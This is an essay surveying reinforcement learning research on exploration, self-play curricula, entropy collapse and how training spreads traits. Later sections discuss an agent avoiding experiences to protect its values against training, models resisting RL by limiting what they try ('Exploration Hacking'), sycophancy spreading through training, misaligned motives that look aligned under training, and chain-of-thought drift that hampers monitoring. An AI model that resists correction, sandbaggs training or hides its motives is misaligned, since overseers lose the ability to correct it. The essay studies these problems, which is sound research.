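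McKee, Gemp and colleagues (2020), in *Social Diversity and Social Preferences in Mixed-Motive Reinforcement Learning*, varied how much agents in a group differed in their preferences for dividing rewards between themselves and others. They again set these preferences through the reward. In two games where the players' interests partly conflicted, agents from mixed groups developed more general and more successful policies than agents from uniform ones. A plausible reason is that partners who behave differently create situations that copies of one agent would not.

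### Language models that set their own problems

A language model can also generate its own training tasks. One copy, the proposer, writes problems, and another, the solver, attempts them. *Preventing Curriculum Collapse in Self-Evolving Reasoning Systems* (2026) describes an early example, Absolute Zero (2025). A single model wrote and solved programming puzzles, and a program ran the code to check the answers. This training also improved the model's mathematics. SPIRAL (2025) stayed closer to board games by having a model play text-based zero-sum games against itself. R-Zero (2025) started both the proposer and the solver from one base model. According to *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026), its successor, Agent0, extended the approach to models that use tools.

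The proposer's job is to find problems at the edge of the solver's ability, since the solver learns nothing when all its attempts earn the same reward. Absolute Zero can check answers by running code, but R-Zero has no outside checker. As *Vocabulary Dropout for Curriculum Diversity in LLM Co-Evolution* (2026) explains, it rewards the proposer according to how consistently the solver answers. A simple rule of this kind is

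$$R = 1 - |2s - 1|$$

where *s* is the share of the solver's answers that match its most common answer. If all eight answers agree, the proposer gets nothing. If six agree it gets 0.5, and if four agree it gets the full reward of 1.

This rule rewards problems of the right difficulty, regardless of subject. A proposer that writes algebra problems nine times in ten can earn full reward by making them slightly harder each time, and it gets no information about the geometry problems it never writes. The solver then cannot practise geometry, whatever its own inclinations. *Toward LLM Self-Play Under Data Scarcity* (2026) argues that proposers favour tidy, familiar tasks and neglect rare but demanding ones, such as subtle metaphors and unusual logical paradoxes.

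Several 2026 papers report that the range of problems does narrow. In experiments with R-Zero on models with 4 and 8 billion weights, *Vocabulary Dropout* found that the proposer's problems stagnated early in training, around when the solver stopped improving. The paper suggests that self-play in games avoids this because the rules constrain both players, whereas nothing outside the model confirms that a written question is hard.

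Simple measures of variety can miss repetition. *R-Diverse* (2026) found that a proposer can write varied problems within each batch but return to the same kinds in later rounds, much like the cycles in StarCraft. Its problems can also differ in wording while requiring the same reasoning. For example, a proposer might replace trains with boats and apples with coins, leaving the solver to practise the same skill.

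### When the model also supplies the reward

In some of these systems, the solver too earns its reward when its answer matches the one it gives most often. Suppose it answers a problem eight times, five times with 12, which is wrong, and three times with 14, which is right. The GRPO formula then gives each wrong answer an advantage of +0.77 and each right one −1.29. Training makes the wrong answer more likely, so its majority will probably be larger next time.

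With only two possible answers and very large groups, a model that starts out right 51% of the time ends up always right, and one that starts out right 49% of the time ends up always wrong. In groups of eight, chance would often decide the outcome. Voting works well for a model whose usual answer is correct, which helps explain why rewarding the most common answer improved Qwen's mathematics nearly as much as rewarding the correct one. Such a reward can make a model more consistent, but it can't correct a usual answer that is wrong.

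In *Survive or Collapse*, Pu, Weng and colleagues (2026) studied whether the reward or the choice of problems does more to keep training stable. They varied the reward and the gate, a filter on which of the proposer's problems enter training. A strict gate prevented collapse with every reward they tested, including self-agreement, while none of the rewards prevented it without the gate.

When the solver's reward still came from self-agreement, training collapsed faster if the proposer had access to the true answers. This proposer concentrated on clean problems, on which the solver could most quickly come to agree with itself without being right. For these systems, the selection of problems mattered more than the accuracy of the reward, which fits the view that what a learner encounters can limit what it learns. But collapse is a loss of skill, and Pu and colleagues did not compare models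 with different starting dispositions.

### Whether ideal self-play removes the influence of style

Game theory provides an objection to this. In a two-player zero-sum game, where one player's gain is the other's loss, a player can guarantee a certain average result, called the game's value, whatever the opponent does. In a Nash equilibrium, neither player can gain by changing strategy alone, and every equilibrium gives the same value. If self-play always approaches an equilibrium, a player's original style cannot affect how well it eventually does.

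A theorem to this effect exists for a procedure called fictitious play, in which a player finds a best response each round to an even mixture of all its opponent's past strategies. Vinyals and colleagues note that this mixture converges to an equilibrium. In rock-paper-scissors, a player's history will end up close to one-third of each move whether the player begins by always choosing rock or always choosing scissors.

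The theorem assumes unlimited rounds with an exact best response in each, and its guarantee covers the mixture of strategies, not the latest one. Ordinary self-play trains against the latest version, so it can cycle without approaching an equilibrium. AlphaStar's league comes closer to the theorem because it keeps past players as opponents, but it still finds its responses by training a network for a limited time.

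A best response is hard to find if it requires moves that the learner rarely tries. Years of self-play did not produce the cyclic attack, a good response to KataGo, but a separate network with a different goal found it. KataGo won fewer than 3% of its games against the cyclic adversary, whereas a player at equilibrium would win at least half its games against any opponent if it took each colour equally often. The cyclic adversary, KataGo and a human amateur form a circle in which each beats one of the others and loses to the other. Wang and colleagues mention an argument that such circles should be rare among strong players of real games.

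Even a perfect equilibrium would determine only the game's value, not every skill a player learns. A player who mixes rock, paper and scissors evenly cannot lose on average, but also cannot take advantage of someone who always plays rock. Lantz makes the same point about poker, where unexploitable play wins less than it could against weak opponents. Two players can therefore be equally safe in the worst case and still differ in how well they exploit mistakes.

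The theorem also doesn't cover games that are not zero-sum, such as Cleanup and Harvest, or setups where a proposer and solver can both gain. Suppose two copies of a model meet in a corridor, and each earns 1 if both keep to the same side, left or right, and 0 otherwise. If the model chooses left with probability *p*, then keeping left earns *p* on average and keeping right earns 1 − *p*. Exact training makes left more likely if *p* starts above one-half and less likely if it starts below. A model that starts at 60% therefore learns to always keep left, and one that starts at 40% learns to always keep right. If these two models then meet each other, they always choose different sides and earn 0, even though each always earns 1 with its own copy.

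## Whether designers can take exploration out of the model's hands

Developers don't have to leave as much of the choice of lessons to the model as self-play does. They decide how random the model's attempts are, what earns extra reward, and whether the model also learns from attempts it did not make. A critic of premise 2 can say that developers set exploration through the training method, and that dispositions affect it only as far as developers allow. AlphaStar's league, which kept bringing back strategies the agents might have dropped, is an example of such control.

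Developers have five main techniques for changing what a model tries or learns from.

| Technique | What it changes | What still depends on the model |
|---|---|---|
| Random actions | Now and then, a random action replaces the model's choice | Everything the model does before and after that step |
| Entropy bonus | Extra reward for spreading probability over more actions | Which approaches it can put together at all |
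| Novelty reward | Extra reward for reaching unfamiliar situations | What counts as unfamiliar, given what it has already seen |
| Demonstrations | The model imitates attempts by a person or a stronger model | What it does once it leaves the demonstrated path |
| Another agent's data | Scored attempts by another agent replace some or all of its own | How it judges actions that the data rarely contain |

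### Random actions and entropy bonuses

Random actions work best when a single unusual step is enough. In the common ε-greedy scheme, an agent takes the action it rates highest, except that with probability ε it picks one at random. Suppose an agent in a maze has four possible moves and ε is 0.1. Each move then has a 0.025 chance of being picked at random, so a five-move detour that the agent would never choose itself comes up about once in 100 million tries. Careful debugging takes a language model thousands of tokens, and one random token mid-answer is more likely to produce a typo than a new method.

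With language models, developers can instead raise the sampling temperature, which flattens the probabilities. If the model chose its method in a single step, a temperature of 2 would raise careful debugging from 2% of attempts to 12.5%. But raising the temperature never changes the order of the methods from most to least likely.

An entropy bonus goes further because it changes what training aims for. Entropy measures how evenly a policy spreads its probability:

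$$H = -\sum_i p_i \log p_i$$

A policy that always does the same thing has an entropy of zero. With the bonus, training maximises the average reward plus β times *H*, where β sets the size of the bonus. If each action has its own logit and a fixed reward, following the exact gradient then leads to

$$p_i = \frac{e^{r_i/\beta}}{\sum_j e^{r_j/\beta}}$$

from any starting point. Two methods that earn the same reward end up equally common, whereas without the bonus the one that started ahead would take over. In this simple setting the critic is right, since the bonus removes the influence of starting dispositions even in ties.

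The bonus also speeds up learning in the practice example. With β = 0.1, the new method, which starts at 2% of attempts, becomes the more likely one at about update 780 instead of 1,780.

But a language model may choose among 100,000 tokens at every step. If one token earned a reward of 0.9 and the rest earned 0, β = 0.1 would give the good token a probability of only 7.5%, because the bonus for spreading probability over so many bad tokens would outweigh the reward. Halving β would raise the good token's probability above 99.8%, but the bonus would then be too small to stop the new method in the practice example from becoming less likely at first. Hamid, Orney and colleagues (2025) add in *Polychromic Objectives for Reinforcement Learning* that entropy bonuses often vary individual tokens without producing different approaches to the task.

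### Why training narrows what a model tries

Without such measures, RL tends to make a model's attempts more alike. Petrenko, Lipkin and colleagues (2026), in *Entropy-Preserving Reinforcement Learning*, use the policy gradient to show why. Rewarding an action that is already common makes the policy narrower, and rewarding a rare one makes it more varied. Penalties have the opposite effects. As in the bandit models, more likely actions also carry more weight, so a model whose usual answers are mostly right loses variety fastest.

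They trained two Qwen-3 models on competition mathematics and on AppWorld, a test in which an agent completes tasks with software tools. GRPO removed nearly 90% of the entropy during training. A method that made only one update from each batch of attempts removed considerably less. Runs that kept more entropy throughout training tended to score higher, and this tendency was clearer on AppWorld than on mathematics.

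In another experiment, Petrenko and colleagues trained the 8-billion-weight model on one of the two tasks and then on the other. Models that had lost their variety under GRPO did much worse on the second task than models trained with methods that preserve it. This is close to what premise 4 predicts, since a narrow range of habits left over from one task limited what the models could learn from the next. But each model seems to have kept the same training method in the second stage, so the result doesn't separate the effect of the starting habits from the effect of the method.

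DAPO, one of the methods that preserve variety, changes the clipping limits. Under the usual 20% limit, one batch can raise a token's probability from 1% to only 1.2%, while very likely tokens never reach the upper limit. DAPO raises the upper limit to 28% and leaves the lower one at 20%, which mainly helps tokens that the model rarely picks.

Petrenko and colleagues also found that rounding can undo this. Common training software stores the logarithms of the probabilities in a 16-bit format, and the rounding errors make increases in probability reach their limit too early and decreases too late. When they fixed this and trained in a more precise 16-bit format, DAPO went from losing entropy on AppWorld to gaining it. So some of the reported collapse may come from numerical error rather than from the developer's design or the model's dispositions. With the more precise format, the method that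 makes one update per batch set what was then the record on AppWorld, without any bonus for variety.

Their own methods adjust the pressure during training. One gives rare successes more credit and, on average, rare failures a smaller penalty, which should also weaken the hot stove effect. The controller measures the model's entropy at the start and corrects any drift from that level. It therefore preserves the variety the model started with but doesn't add new approaches.

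### Rewarding a varied set of attempts

Hamid and colleagues reward variety between whole attempts instead of between tokens. Their polychromic objective scores a set of attempts by multiplying its average reward by its variety. Variety is the share of attempts that differ from one another, or zero if all are alike. For the date bug, sets of four might score as follows.

| Set of four attempts | Average reward | Variety | Score |
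|---|---|---|---|
| Four careful repairs, all pass | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Three careful repairs pass, one history search fails | 0.75 | 0.5 | 0.375 |
| A careful repair and a guess pass, a history search and a full rewrite fail | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |

Every attempt in a set gets the same advantage, based on how the set's score compares with the average set's. In the bottom row, the failed history search would share the credit. The model could therefore keep practising a method that doesn't work yet, which the ordinary update prevents in the practice example.

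They tested the objective on small networks that had first learned from demonstrations to carry out instructions in grid worlds, such as fetching a ball from another room. On the Pickup task, success rose from 21.4% before RL to 33.4% with PPO, a standard policy gradient method, and to 63.2% with polychromic PPO. Polychromic PPO beat the best of the other methods on three of the five tasks and roughly equalled it on the other two. With many attempts per task, the ordinary methods solved fewer tasks than the network did before RL, while polychromic PPO matched or beat the original network at nearly every number of attempts.

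The largest difference appeared when the agents had to start from unfamiliar positions. In the Four Rooms task, the agent trained with ordinary PPO succeeded 89.2% of the time from its usual start but only 15.3% of the time from random places in other rooms. The polychromic agent's success rate dropped from 92.4% to 88.7%. Some of this advantage may come from practice in more places, because Hamid and colleagues' method of collecting attempts restarts the agent from intermediate points.

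The method needs tasks that can be restarted partway through and a measure of how much attempts differ. In the grid worlds, two attempts counted as different if the agent visited different sets of rooms. It is much harder to specify when two programs or two proofs take different approaches, and a poor measure would reward superficial differences.

### When the agent is paid to look for novelty

A novelty reward gives an agent extra reward for reaching situations it has rarely seen. One version that Hamid and colleagues tested adds a bonus proportional to 1/√*N*, where *N* is how often the agent has taken an action in a given situation. The bonus falls to half its original size by the fourth time and a tenth by the hundredth. On Pickup, the bonus raised the success rate of REINFORCE, a simple policy gradient method, from 39.8% to 56%, but lowered PPO's from 33.4% to 27.8%.

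The noisy-television problem is a well-known difficulty with such rewards. Suppose a maze contains a screen showing random static, and the agent counts each new image as a new situation. The bonus for walking down a corridor fades as the corridor becomes familiar, but the bonus for watching the screen never fades because every frame of static is new. The agent may therefore stop exploring the maze.

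Exploration here still depends on the agent's preferences, because the agent has acquired a preference for novelty. This preference can draw it away from useful experience as easily as a preference for guessing can. A better definition of novelty may solve the problem with static, but every definition makes the agent favour some experiences over others.

### Learning from someone else's attempts

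Demonstrations appear to remove the problem, because the developer can show the model the method it never tries. Unlike the policy gradient, imitation does not slow down when the method is rare, and Llama improved at Countdown after imitating solutions that used backtracking.

Still, Zhou, Li and colleagues (2025) argue in *ExPO* that the most useful examples are those the model was already fairly likely to produce. They estimate how much a single training step on an example improves the model's average reward. The main term in the estimate is proportional to the probability the model gives that example, so a perfect solution in a style unfamiliar to the model contributes almost nothing at first. The estimate covers only one step, though, and repeated imitation makes the example more likely each time, so a low starting probability delays learning but need not prevent it.

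Their own method gives the model a question and its correct answer, and asks it to explain the answer. The model then trains on its explanation alongside ordinary GRPO. Knowing the answer makes the reasoning more likely to be right, and the wording stays close to the model's own. They tested this with a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on MATH, a set of competition problems at five levels of difficulty.

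| Training | Level 4 solved | Level 5 solved |
|---|---|---|
| None, 128 attempts per problem | 42% | 9% |
| GRPO, 4 attempts | 39% | 2% |
| GRPO with expert solutions, 4 attempts | 65% | 12% |
| GRPO with the model's own explanations, 4 attempts | 76% | 23% |

After training on its own explanations, the model solved more of the hardest problems in 4 attempts than the original did in 128. RL with the right examples can therefore help a model solve problems it couldn't solve before, contrary to the pattern Yue and colleagues found for RL alone. But expert solutions also raised the level 5 figure from 2% to 12%, so an example can be useful even if the model is unlikely to produce it. In a separate comparison using a different training method, the model's own explanations beat expert solutions in seven of eight cases, with one Llama model on MATH as the exception.

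In some kinds of RL, an agent can fail to learn from data that another agent collected. Ostrovski, Castro and Dabney (2021), in *The Difficulty of Passive Learning in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained pairs of agents with the same network design on Atari games. Each agent estimated how much future reward every action would bring. The active agent played, usually taking the action with the highest estimate, and both agents learned from its games in the same order. Across 57 games, the passive agent generally failed to learn to play well from data that had been enough for the active agent.

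The design followed a 1963 experiment by Held and Hein, in which two young animals received the same visual input but only one controlled their movement. Only the animal in control developed normal vision.

Ostrovski and colleagues then copied a trained agent, froze the original and kept training the copy on data from the original's play. The copy started with the same skill and dispositions, but in all but the easiest games it quickly got worse. This was probably because the original took some actions too rarely for the copy to learn their value from the data, so the copy's estimates for them were sometimes too high. An agent that learns from its own play tries overrated actions and corrects its estimates when they fail, but the copy learned only from the original's play.

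The gap between the two agents shrank substantially when 10–20% of the passive agent's data came from its own games, and disappeared at 50%. It also shrank when the active agent made more random moves, which gave the data better coverage. The developer can therefore have another agent do half of the exploration without harm, but cannot have it do all of the exploration.

These results may not apply to a language model that imitates worked solutions, because it does not estimate the value of every action it could have taken. Even in Atari, when the passive network learned to reproduce all of its partner's estimates, the gap shrank greatly, and in some games it closed.

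### Good attempts that teach the model nothing

A model can also try a good action and fail to learn it. Berseth (2025), in *Is Exploration or Optimization the Problem for Deep Reinforcement Learning?*, compared agents' average scores with the best 5% of the runs they had produced during training. The best runs typically scored two to three times as much as the trained agent. On Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game that is hard to explore, an agent's average score stayed near zero even though it had produced many high-scoring runs.

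Part of any such gap is luck, since the best 5% of runs will beat the average even for an agent that has learned all it can. Berseth therefore also used games without chance events, where repeating the same moves always gives the same score, and still found a large gap. The agents' random actions explained some of it. In a simplified version of Breakout, the trained agent came close to its best 5% of runs once it stopped taking random actions, which had helped it explore but also lowered its scores. On HalfCheetah, an easier task in which a simulated robot learns to run, the gap was small.

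Adding a novelty reward raised the agents' scores but widened the gap between their best runs and their usual play, because the best runs improved more. This limits both sides of the dispute over premise 2. If an agent already fails to learn from half of its good attempts, exploring more may add little skill, whether a developer makes it explore or it is naturally inclined to. Under premise 1, a model must try something to learn it, but trying it may not be enough.

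### Exploration by accident

Some exploration comes from neither the developer's settings nor a stable disposition. *The Phenomenon of Policy Churn* (Schaul, Barreto and colleagues, 2022) studied agents of the same value-estimating kind on Atari games and found that a single update changed the agent's preferred action in about 10% of situations. The paper also surveyed more than 50 researchers, whose median estimate was that such a change would take 1,000 updates.

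Most changes in an agent's preferred action do not improve the policy. Agents that had stopped getting better at Pong still changed their preferred action in about 5% of situations per update. But these changes help the agent explore. In many games, the agents learned well with no random actions after the first 2% of training, because their constantly shifting preferences already led them to try different actions. When Schaul and colleagues removed the random actions and also had the agent play with a network that rarely changed, performance collapsed in most games.

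Premise 2 therefore needs qualifying, because what an agent tries can depend on the instability of its training. The agent's existing estimates still have some influence. A small error is more likely to put a close second choice on top than an action rated very badly, so Schaul and colleagues expect churn to favour actions already close to the best. The effect is probably weaker in language models that sample from their probabilities. If two options have similar values, a small change can reverse the choice of an agent that always takes the best one, but it barely alters how often a sampling model picks each.

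### An agent that avoids changing its own values

So far, dispositions have limited exploration without any foresight on the model's part. Turner (2022), in *Reward is not the optimization target*, describes how a more capable agent might protect its values by deciding what not to try. The argument has five steps:

1. Reward reinforces certain ways of acting and thinking. It does not automatically make the agent want reward.
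2. Early reinforcement builds values around what the agent was dealing with at the time, such as putting rubbish in a bin.
3. The theorems that guarantee convergence to the most rewarding policy assume that the learner keeps trying everything, which real agents do not do.
4. An agent that understands its situation can predict how a new experience would change its values.
5. If the change would lead to less of what the agent values now, it has a reason to avoid the experience.

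Suppose a person presses a button to reward a robot each time it puts rubbish in a bin. The robot works out that it could press the button itself, and that doing so would make it more likely to press the button again. If the robot values putting rubbish away, it leaves the button alone, because it would put away less rubbish if it spent its time pressing the button. Turner compares this to a person who avoids an addictive drug because of what the drug would make them want.

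The second step draws on shard theory, a related account of how values form. According to *The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022), a summary from the Center for Human-Compatible AI, Quintin Pope and Turner describe values as "shards", influences on decisions that reinforcement creates and particular contexts activate. For example, if seeing a friend smile is rewarding, the thoughts that led to the meeting become stronger, and the person develops a tendency to seek out friends. *Shard Theory*, an overview of the research programme, applies the same idea to artificial agents and aims to explain which values follow from which patterns of reinforcement.

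The first step fits the mathematics, since the policy gradient only changes how likely the model is to act in certain ways. Brown and Young's maze agents give the second some support, because they still favoured blue objects and diamonds long after those had stopped earning reward. Language models may be different because their pretraining data includes text about reward, so a thought about how to earn it can be among the first things that RL reinforces. Turner noted in the essay that pretraining might change the argument but did not analyse how.

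The third step is correct about the theorems, and as Turner points out, a real-world agent that tried every action would soon destroy itself.

Most of the dispute concerns the last two steps. In the comments on Turner's essay, Jacob Cannell objects that an agent able to predict how reward will change it can also predict the reward, and will pursue it. Cannell is right if the agent ranks its plans by predicted reward, but an agent that ranks them by values it learned earlier can treat a large predicted reward as a warning.

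Paul Christiano raises a different problem in the same discussion. Whenever the reward doesn't match the intended task, a policy that does whatever earns reward will score higher than one that does the task, so training should gradually favour it. Steven Byrnes replies that this happens only if the agent encounters such cases, and an agent that already values the task may avoid them. That reply works for a single recognisable experience, such as pressing a button, but less well for small mismatches that turn up everywhere. If a grader gives slightly higher scores to programs with long comments, for example, a coding model will be rewarded for longer comments in nearly every group of attempts, and could avoid this only by never varying their length.

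### Forced attempts and updates the agent does not choose

Even when a model can recognise an experience, it has to avoid it almost perfectly. The training algorithm reinforces whatever earns reward, and the model cannot refuse an update that would conflict with its values. Over 10,000 groups of 16 attempts, an action with a probability of one in a million has about a 15% chance of occurring. An action with a probability of one in 10,000 will occur about 16 times, and if it earns more reward than the average attempt, each occurrence makes the next one more likely. Updates that reinforce other behaviour can also change the weights that the avoidance depends on.

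The developer can also force the attempt. Suppose the model in the practice example would choose the new method 2% of the time, and the developer makes 30% of its attempts open with that method. The effect depends on how the algorithm treats the forced openings:

- If it fully corrects for the mismatch, it multiplies the effect of each such attempt by 0.02/0.30, or about 0.07. The average update is then the same as if the model had chosen freely, so forcing only makes the updates less noisy.
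- If it treats the opening as part of the prompt, the model learns only from what it writes afterwards, but at full strength. The new method would then match the old one after about 23 updates instead of 400, although nothing would directly train the model to open that way by itself.
- If it treats the opening as the model's own choice, it also trains the habit, which weakens while the method does worse than average and strengthens once it does better.

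Forcing the opening and counting it as part of the prompt is thus a strong reply to premise 2. The model gets the practice whether or not it is inclined to seek it, so Turner's agent could not avoid the experience simply by choosing something else. To resist the training, the agent would have to do the forced task badly, which it could still do because the developer has fixed only the first line. *Exploration Hacking* (2026) found that language models can resist RL by limiting what they try, but that current frontier models do not do so on their own.

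Forcing also requires the developer to know what is missing. A developer who notices that the coding model never searches a project's history can write the opening line, provide a few demonstrations or count history searches as a separate approach when measuring variety. Developers can't do any of this for a method nobody has thought of. Random actions, novelty rewards and entropy bonuses don't require anyone to identify the method, but they rarely produce a long, coherent sequence of steps the model was not already inclined to attempt.

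## How learning a skill changes what a model is inclined to do

When a developer trains a model to practise a method, the updates that teach the skill can also change the model's inclinations. GRPO credits a successful attempt as a whole, so it reinforces the fix for the date bug along with the tone of the answer, the reasoning, and whatever aim lay behind them. According to *Puria's Shortform* (Puria, 2026), highly rewarded behaviour becomes more skilful, and at the same time the motive behind it grows stronger at the expense of other motives the model might have acted on in the same situation.

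### How a trait's average changes

A trait is any measurable property of a model's outputs or internal activity whose average researchers can track. Suppose the coding model sometimes ends its answer with a warning that the code may contain other bugs. The tests ignore the warning, so it has no effect on the reward. Each output gets a trait score *s*, which is 1 if it contains the warning and 0 if it doesn't. If *p* is the probability of each output, the average trait level is

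$$T = \sum p\,s = E[s]$$

A training update changes each output's probability from *p* to *p*′. The ratio ω = *p*′/*p* is above 1 for outputs that became more likely and below 1 for outputs that became less likely. Since the new probabilities add up to 1, the average of ω under the old probabilities is also 1. The update may change the scores too, from *s* to *s* + Δ*s*. The change in the average is then

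$$\Delta T = E[\omega(s+\Delta s)] - E[s] = \underbrace{E[\omega s] - E[\omega]E[s]}_{\text{Cov}(\omega,\,s)} + E[\omega\,\Delta s]$$

The second step multiplies E[*s*] by E[ω], which changes nothing because E[ω] is 1. The covariance is positive if the outputs that gained probability tended to have the trait. George Price published this equation in 1970 to describe how natural selection changes a population from one generation to the next. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, derive it for a model in training and call the covariance the selection term and the last part the transmission term.

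Suppose the coding model debugs carefully in a quarter of its attempts and guesses in the rest. It adds the warning to 80% of the careful attempts and 20% of the guesses. One large update then makes every careful attempt 1.6 times as likely and every guess 0.8 times as likely, whether or not it contains the warning.

| Attempt | Probability before | ω | Probability after | *s* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
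| Careful, with warning | 0.20 | 1.6 | 0.32 | 1 |
| Careful, no warning | 0.05 | 1.6 | 0.08 | 0 |
| Guess, with warning | 0.15 | 0.8 | 0.12 | 1 |
| Guess, no warning | 0.60 | 0.8 | 0.48 | 0 |

The update raises the share of attempts that contain the warning from 35% to 44%. The selection term gives the same increase, since 0.20 × 1.6 + 0.15 × 0.8 − 0.35 = 0.09. The increase comes entirely from the change of method. The share of careful attempts rises by 15 percentage points, and careful attempts contain the warning 60 points more often than guesses do, so the share of attempts with the warning rises by 0.15 × 0.60, or 9 points.

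The transmission term is zero here because an answer that contains the warning still contains it after the update. The term can be nonzero for traits inside the network. Suppose *s* instead measured an internal feature that is active whenever the model writes the warning, and the update weakened that feature from 1 to 0.9 in careful attempts. The transmission term would then be 0.32 × (−0.1), or about −0.03, and the average would rise by only about 6 points.

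The equation contains ω rather than the reward, and the two can differ because a policy gradient also favours whatever is already common. In the earlier example of two methods that always pass, searching the project's history became slightly less common because careful debugging was more common at the start. If the model mentions the history only when searching it, the trait of mentioning it also became rarer, even though every attempt with that trait earned full reward.

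### Traits that rise with a skill

Soubki and colleagues call it trait hitchhiking when a trait that the reward doesn't explicitly target rises or falls. They compare it to an experiment that the geneticist Dmitry Belyaev began in 1959. He bred silver foxes only for tameness, and within a few generations the foxes also had spotted coats, floppy ears and curled tails.

Their first test was a simulation with 512 prompts and 16 possible answers to each. Each answer had a hidden quality that determined its chance of earning a reward, and some answers also had a trait. The researchers controlled how strongly the trait correlated with quality, but the reward never depended on the trait. Over 2,000 GRPO updates, the trait became more common when the correlation was positive and rarer when it was negative. The trait could not spread if no answer had it, however strong the correlation.

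The equation follows from the definitions of an average and a ratio, so its almost perfect fit to these curves was guaranteed. The more informative result is that an accidental correlation at the start was enough to change a trait substantially, even though every run used the same reward function.

Language models have too many possible outputs to sum over, so Soubki and colleagues estimated the covariance from samples. They trained a very small model, Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, on arithmetic questions with four answer options. Except in the control group, each question came with a hint, such as "Another person suggested D." The hints were right 10%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 90% of the time, depending on the run. The reward depended only on whether the answer was correct. Each run had 100 updates, with 16 new questions per update and eight answers to each question, and they repeated every condition three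 times.

The model then answered 512 other questions, each with two different wrong hints, to test how often its answer followed the hint. After training with hints that were right at least half the time, it followed almost every wrong hint. When it trained with less accurate hints or none, changing the hint had almost no effect on its answers by the end of training. The sum of the estimated covariances was within 0.033 of the measured change in every condition.

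Soubki and colleagues call this tendency sycophancy. Unlike the foxes' ears, following a hint could itself earn reward. Guessing among four options gives the right answer 25% of the time, while always following hints that are 50% accurate gives it 50% of the time. Earning reward did not require agreement, but agreeing increased the reward whenever the hints were more reliable than the model's own arithmetic. The disposition was still harmful outside training, where the hints were all wrong.

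In a third experiment, the researchers tracked a network's internal activity while it learned to solve school-level word problems. They used a sparse autoencoder, a second network, to break that activity down into 32,768 separate features. They followed 15 of these: the five that correlated most positively with reward before training, the five that correlated most negatively, and five with almost no correlation. They trained only the layers above the one they were measuring, which kept the transmission term at zero.

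Over 20 updates, the first five features generally became more active and the second five less active, while the control features stayed near their starting levels overall. The estimated and measured changes had a correlation of 0.98. But the features stopped changing after about three to five updates, while the model's accuracy kept improving. Nobody interpreted the features, so it is unclear whether any of them had to do with motivation. Freezing the lower layers would also be impractical in an ordinary training run.

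The Price equation accounts for a change in a trait but does not forecast it, because calculating ω requires the model from both before and after the update. A forecast would also need a rule for how the covariance changes from one update to the next, which Soubki and colleagues leave for later work. Correlation with reward at the start indicated which way most features would move, but not how far they would go or when they would stop.

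The covariance is also a single total, so it doesn't identify what caused the change. The warning in the coding example spread because it accompanied a better method. If it had spread because the grader rewarded warnings directly, the covariance might have been the same, but the developer would have needed a different remedy. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (3 December 2026), written with co-authors from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, addresses this problem with Trait Selection Decomposition, a formal framework for measuring the training pressures that make a trait more or less common. The paper tests the framework on different models and RL pipelines. It aims to help developers identify and remove the pressure that spreads a misaligned trait, and to give researchers a way to test arguments that have so far been mostly qualitative.

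Learning a skill can also change how a model words its reasoning. Reasoning models write out a chain of thought before they answer, and in some of them RL has made this text strange or seemingly nonsensical. Koller (2026), in *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training*, found that this drift happens when the model learns reasoning tasks that require behaviour nobody could have elicited from the base model. The drift therefore came with acquiring a new skill, not with using an old one more often. Koller also proves that rewarding correct answers doesn't limit the drift, whereas supervised training does, and that limiting the drift during RL also limits the expected reward. The second result matters to developers who monitor models by reading their chains of thought.

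### When different motives produce the same actions

A model's motive is harder to see than a warning at the end of its answer. Two copies of the coding model might fix a bug in the same way, one to help the user and the other to get a good grade. If the reward depends only on the fix, it will be the same for both copies.

Geodesic model this with three patterns of thought. One is ineffective and mostly fails. An aligned pattern mostly succeeds, both in training and in unfamiliar situations. A misaligned pattern does just as well in training but behaves differently elsewhere. The model samples a pattern and then an action, and training changes only how often it uses each pattern. The effective reward of a pattern *c* is the average reward of the actions it leads to:

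$$r_c = \sum_a P(a \mid c)\, r(a)$$

The aligned and misaligned patterns have the same action probabilities in training, so their effective rewards are equal. They are mathematically equivalent to two methods that work equally well, and the one that starts out more common becomes even more common relative to the other.

For example, suppose the aligned and misaligned patterns each succeed 90% of the time in training, and the ineffective pattern succeeds 10% of the time. In unfamiliar situations, the misaligned pattern succeeds only 10% of the time. Both copies below start out using the ineffective pattern in 60% of attempts and are trained until they use it in only 5%.

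| | Mostly aligned at the start | Mostly misaligned at the start |
|---|---|---|
| Aligned pattern | 30% → 87% | 10% → 8% |
| Misaligned pattern | 10% → 8% | 30% → 87% |
| Success in training | 42% → 86% | 42% → 86% |
| Success in unfamiliar situations after training | 80% | 16% |

The two copies have identical training curves, so a developer who watched only the reward could not tell them apart. Learning the task also widened the difference between them.

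The result holds only if the motives earn exactly the same reward. A misaligned motive that sometimes leads the model to shirk or cheat during training would earn slightly less if the grader noticed, and training would then favour the aligned one. Geodesic suggest that this might be why models find it hard to pretend to be aligned throughout a training run. A motive focused on the grade could instead earn slightly more by exploiting mistakes in the grading. In both cases, the rewards differ only because the motives lead to different actions during training.

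### Alice and Bob

Barzdukas and colleagues built language models in which learning a task brings an unwanted disposition with it. They used Gemma 3 1B Instruct, a small Google model, and multiple-choice science questions labelled either "Distribution: A" or "Distribution: B". The questions under the two labels were identical. They first trained the model to imitate 1,500 answers by two characters. Alice answers questions labelled A correctly and refuses those labelled B, while Bob does the reverse. Each begins by giving their name, so the researchers could see which character the model was using.

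After imitation, the model answered as Alice about half the time and as Bob the other half, whatever the label. The researchers then ran RL only on questions labelled A, rewarding correct answers. The model learned to answer as Alice almost every time. Its accuracy on A rose from 40% to 63%, close to the original Gemma model's 65%. Its accuracy on B fell from 40% to zero, because Alice refuses those questions. Training on B produced the opposite result.

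Accuracy on A less than doubled, though we would expect it to double if the model went from using Alice half the time to always using her. The increase was smaller because the researchers measured accuracy with the model always choosing its most likely token, which exaggerates small imbalances between the characters. In a preliminary test with ordinary random sampling, accuracy doubled from 30% to 60%.

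Unlike in Geodesic's tie, the reward here clearly favours Alice, because Bob refuses questions labelled A and so earns nothing in training. But the reward never depends on how Alice handles questions labelled B. Her refusals of those questions spread because they belong to the same character as her correct answers, much as the warning spread with careful debugging. The model did not lose the knowledge it needed to answer questions labelled B, since they were the same questions as those labelled A.

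The pattern held for models from three companies, including one with 27 billion weights. It also held when the two sets of questions came from different tests, and when the characters had no names but differed in whether they reasoned in English or Chinese. In another version with six labels, a model trained on any three learned to refuse the other three.

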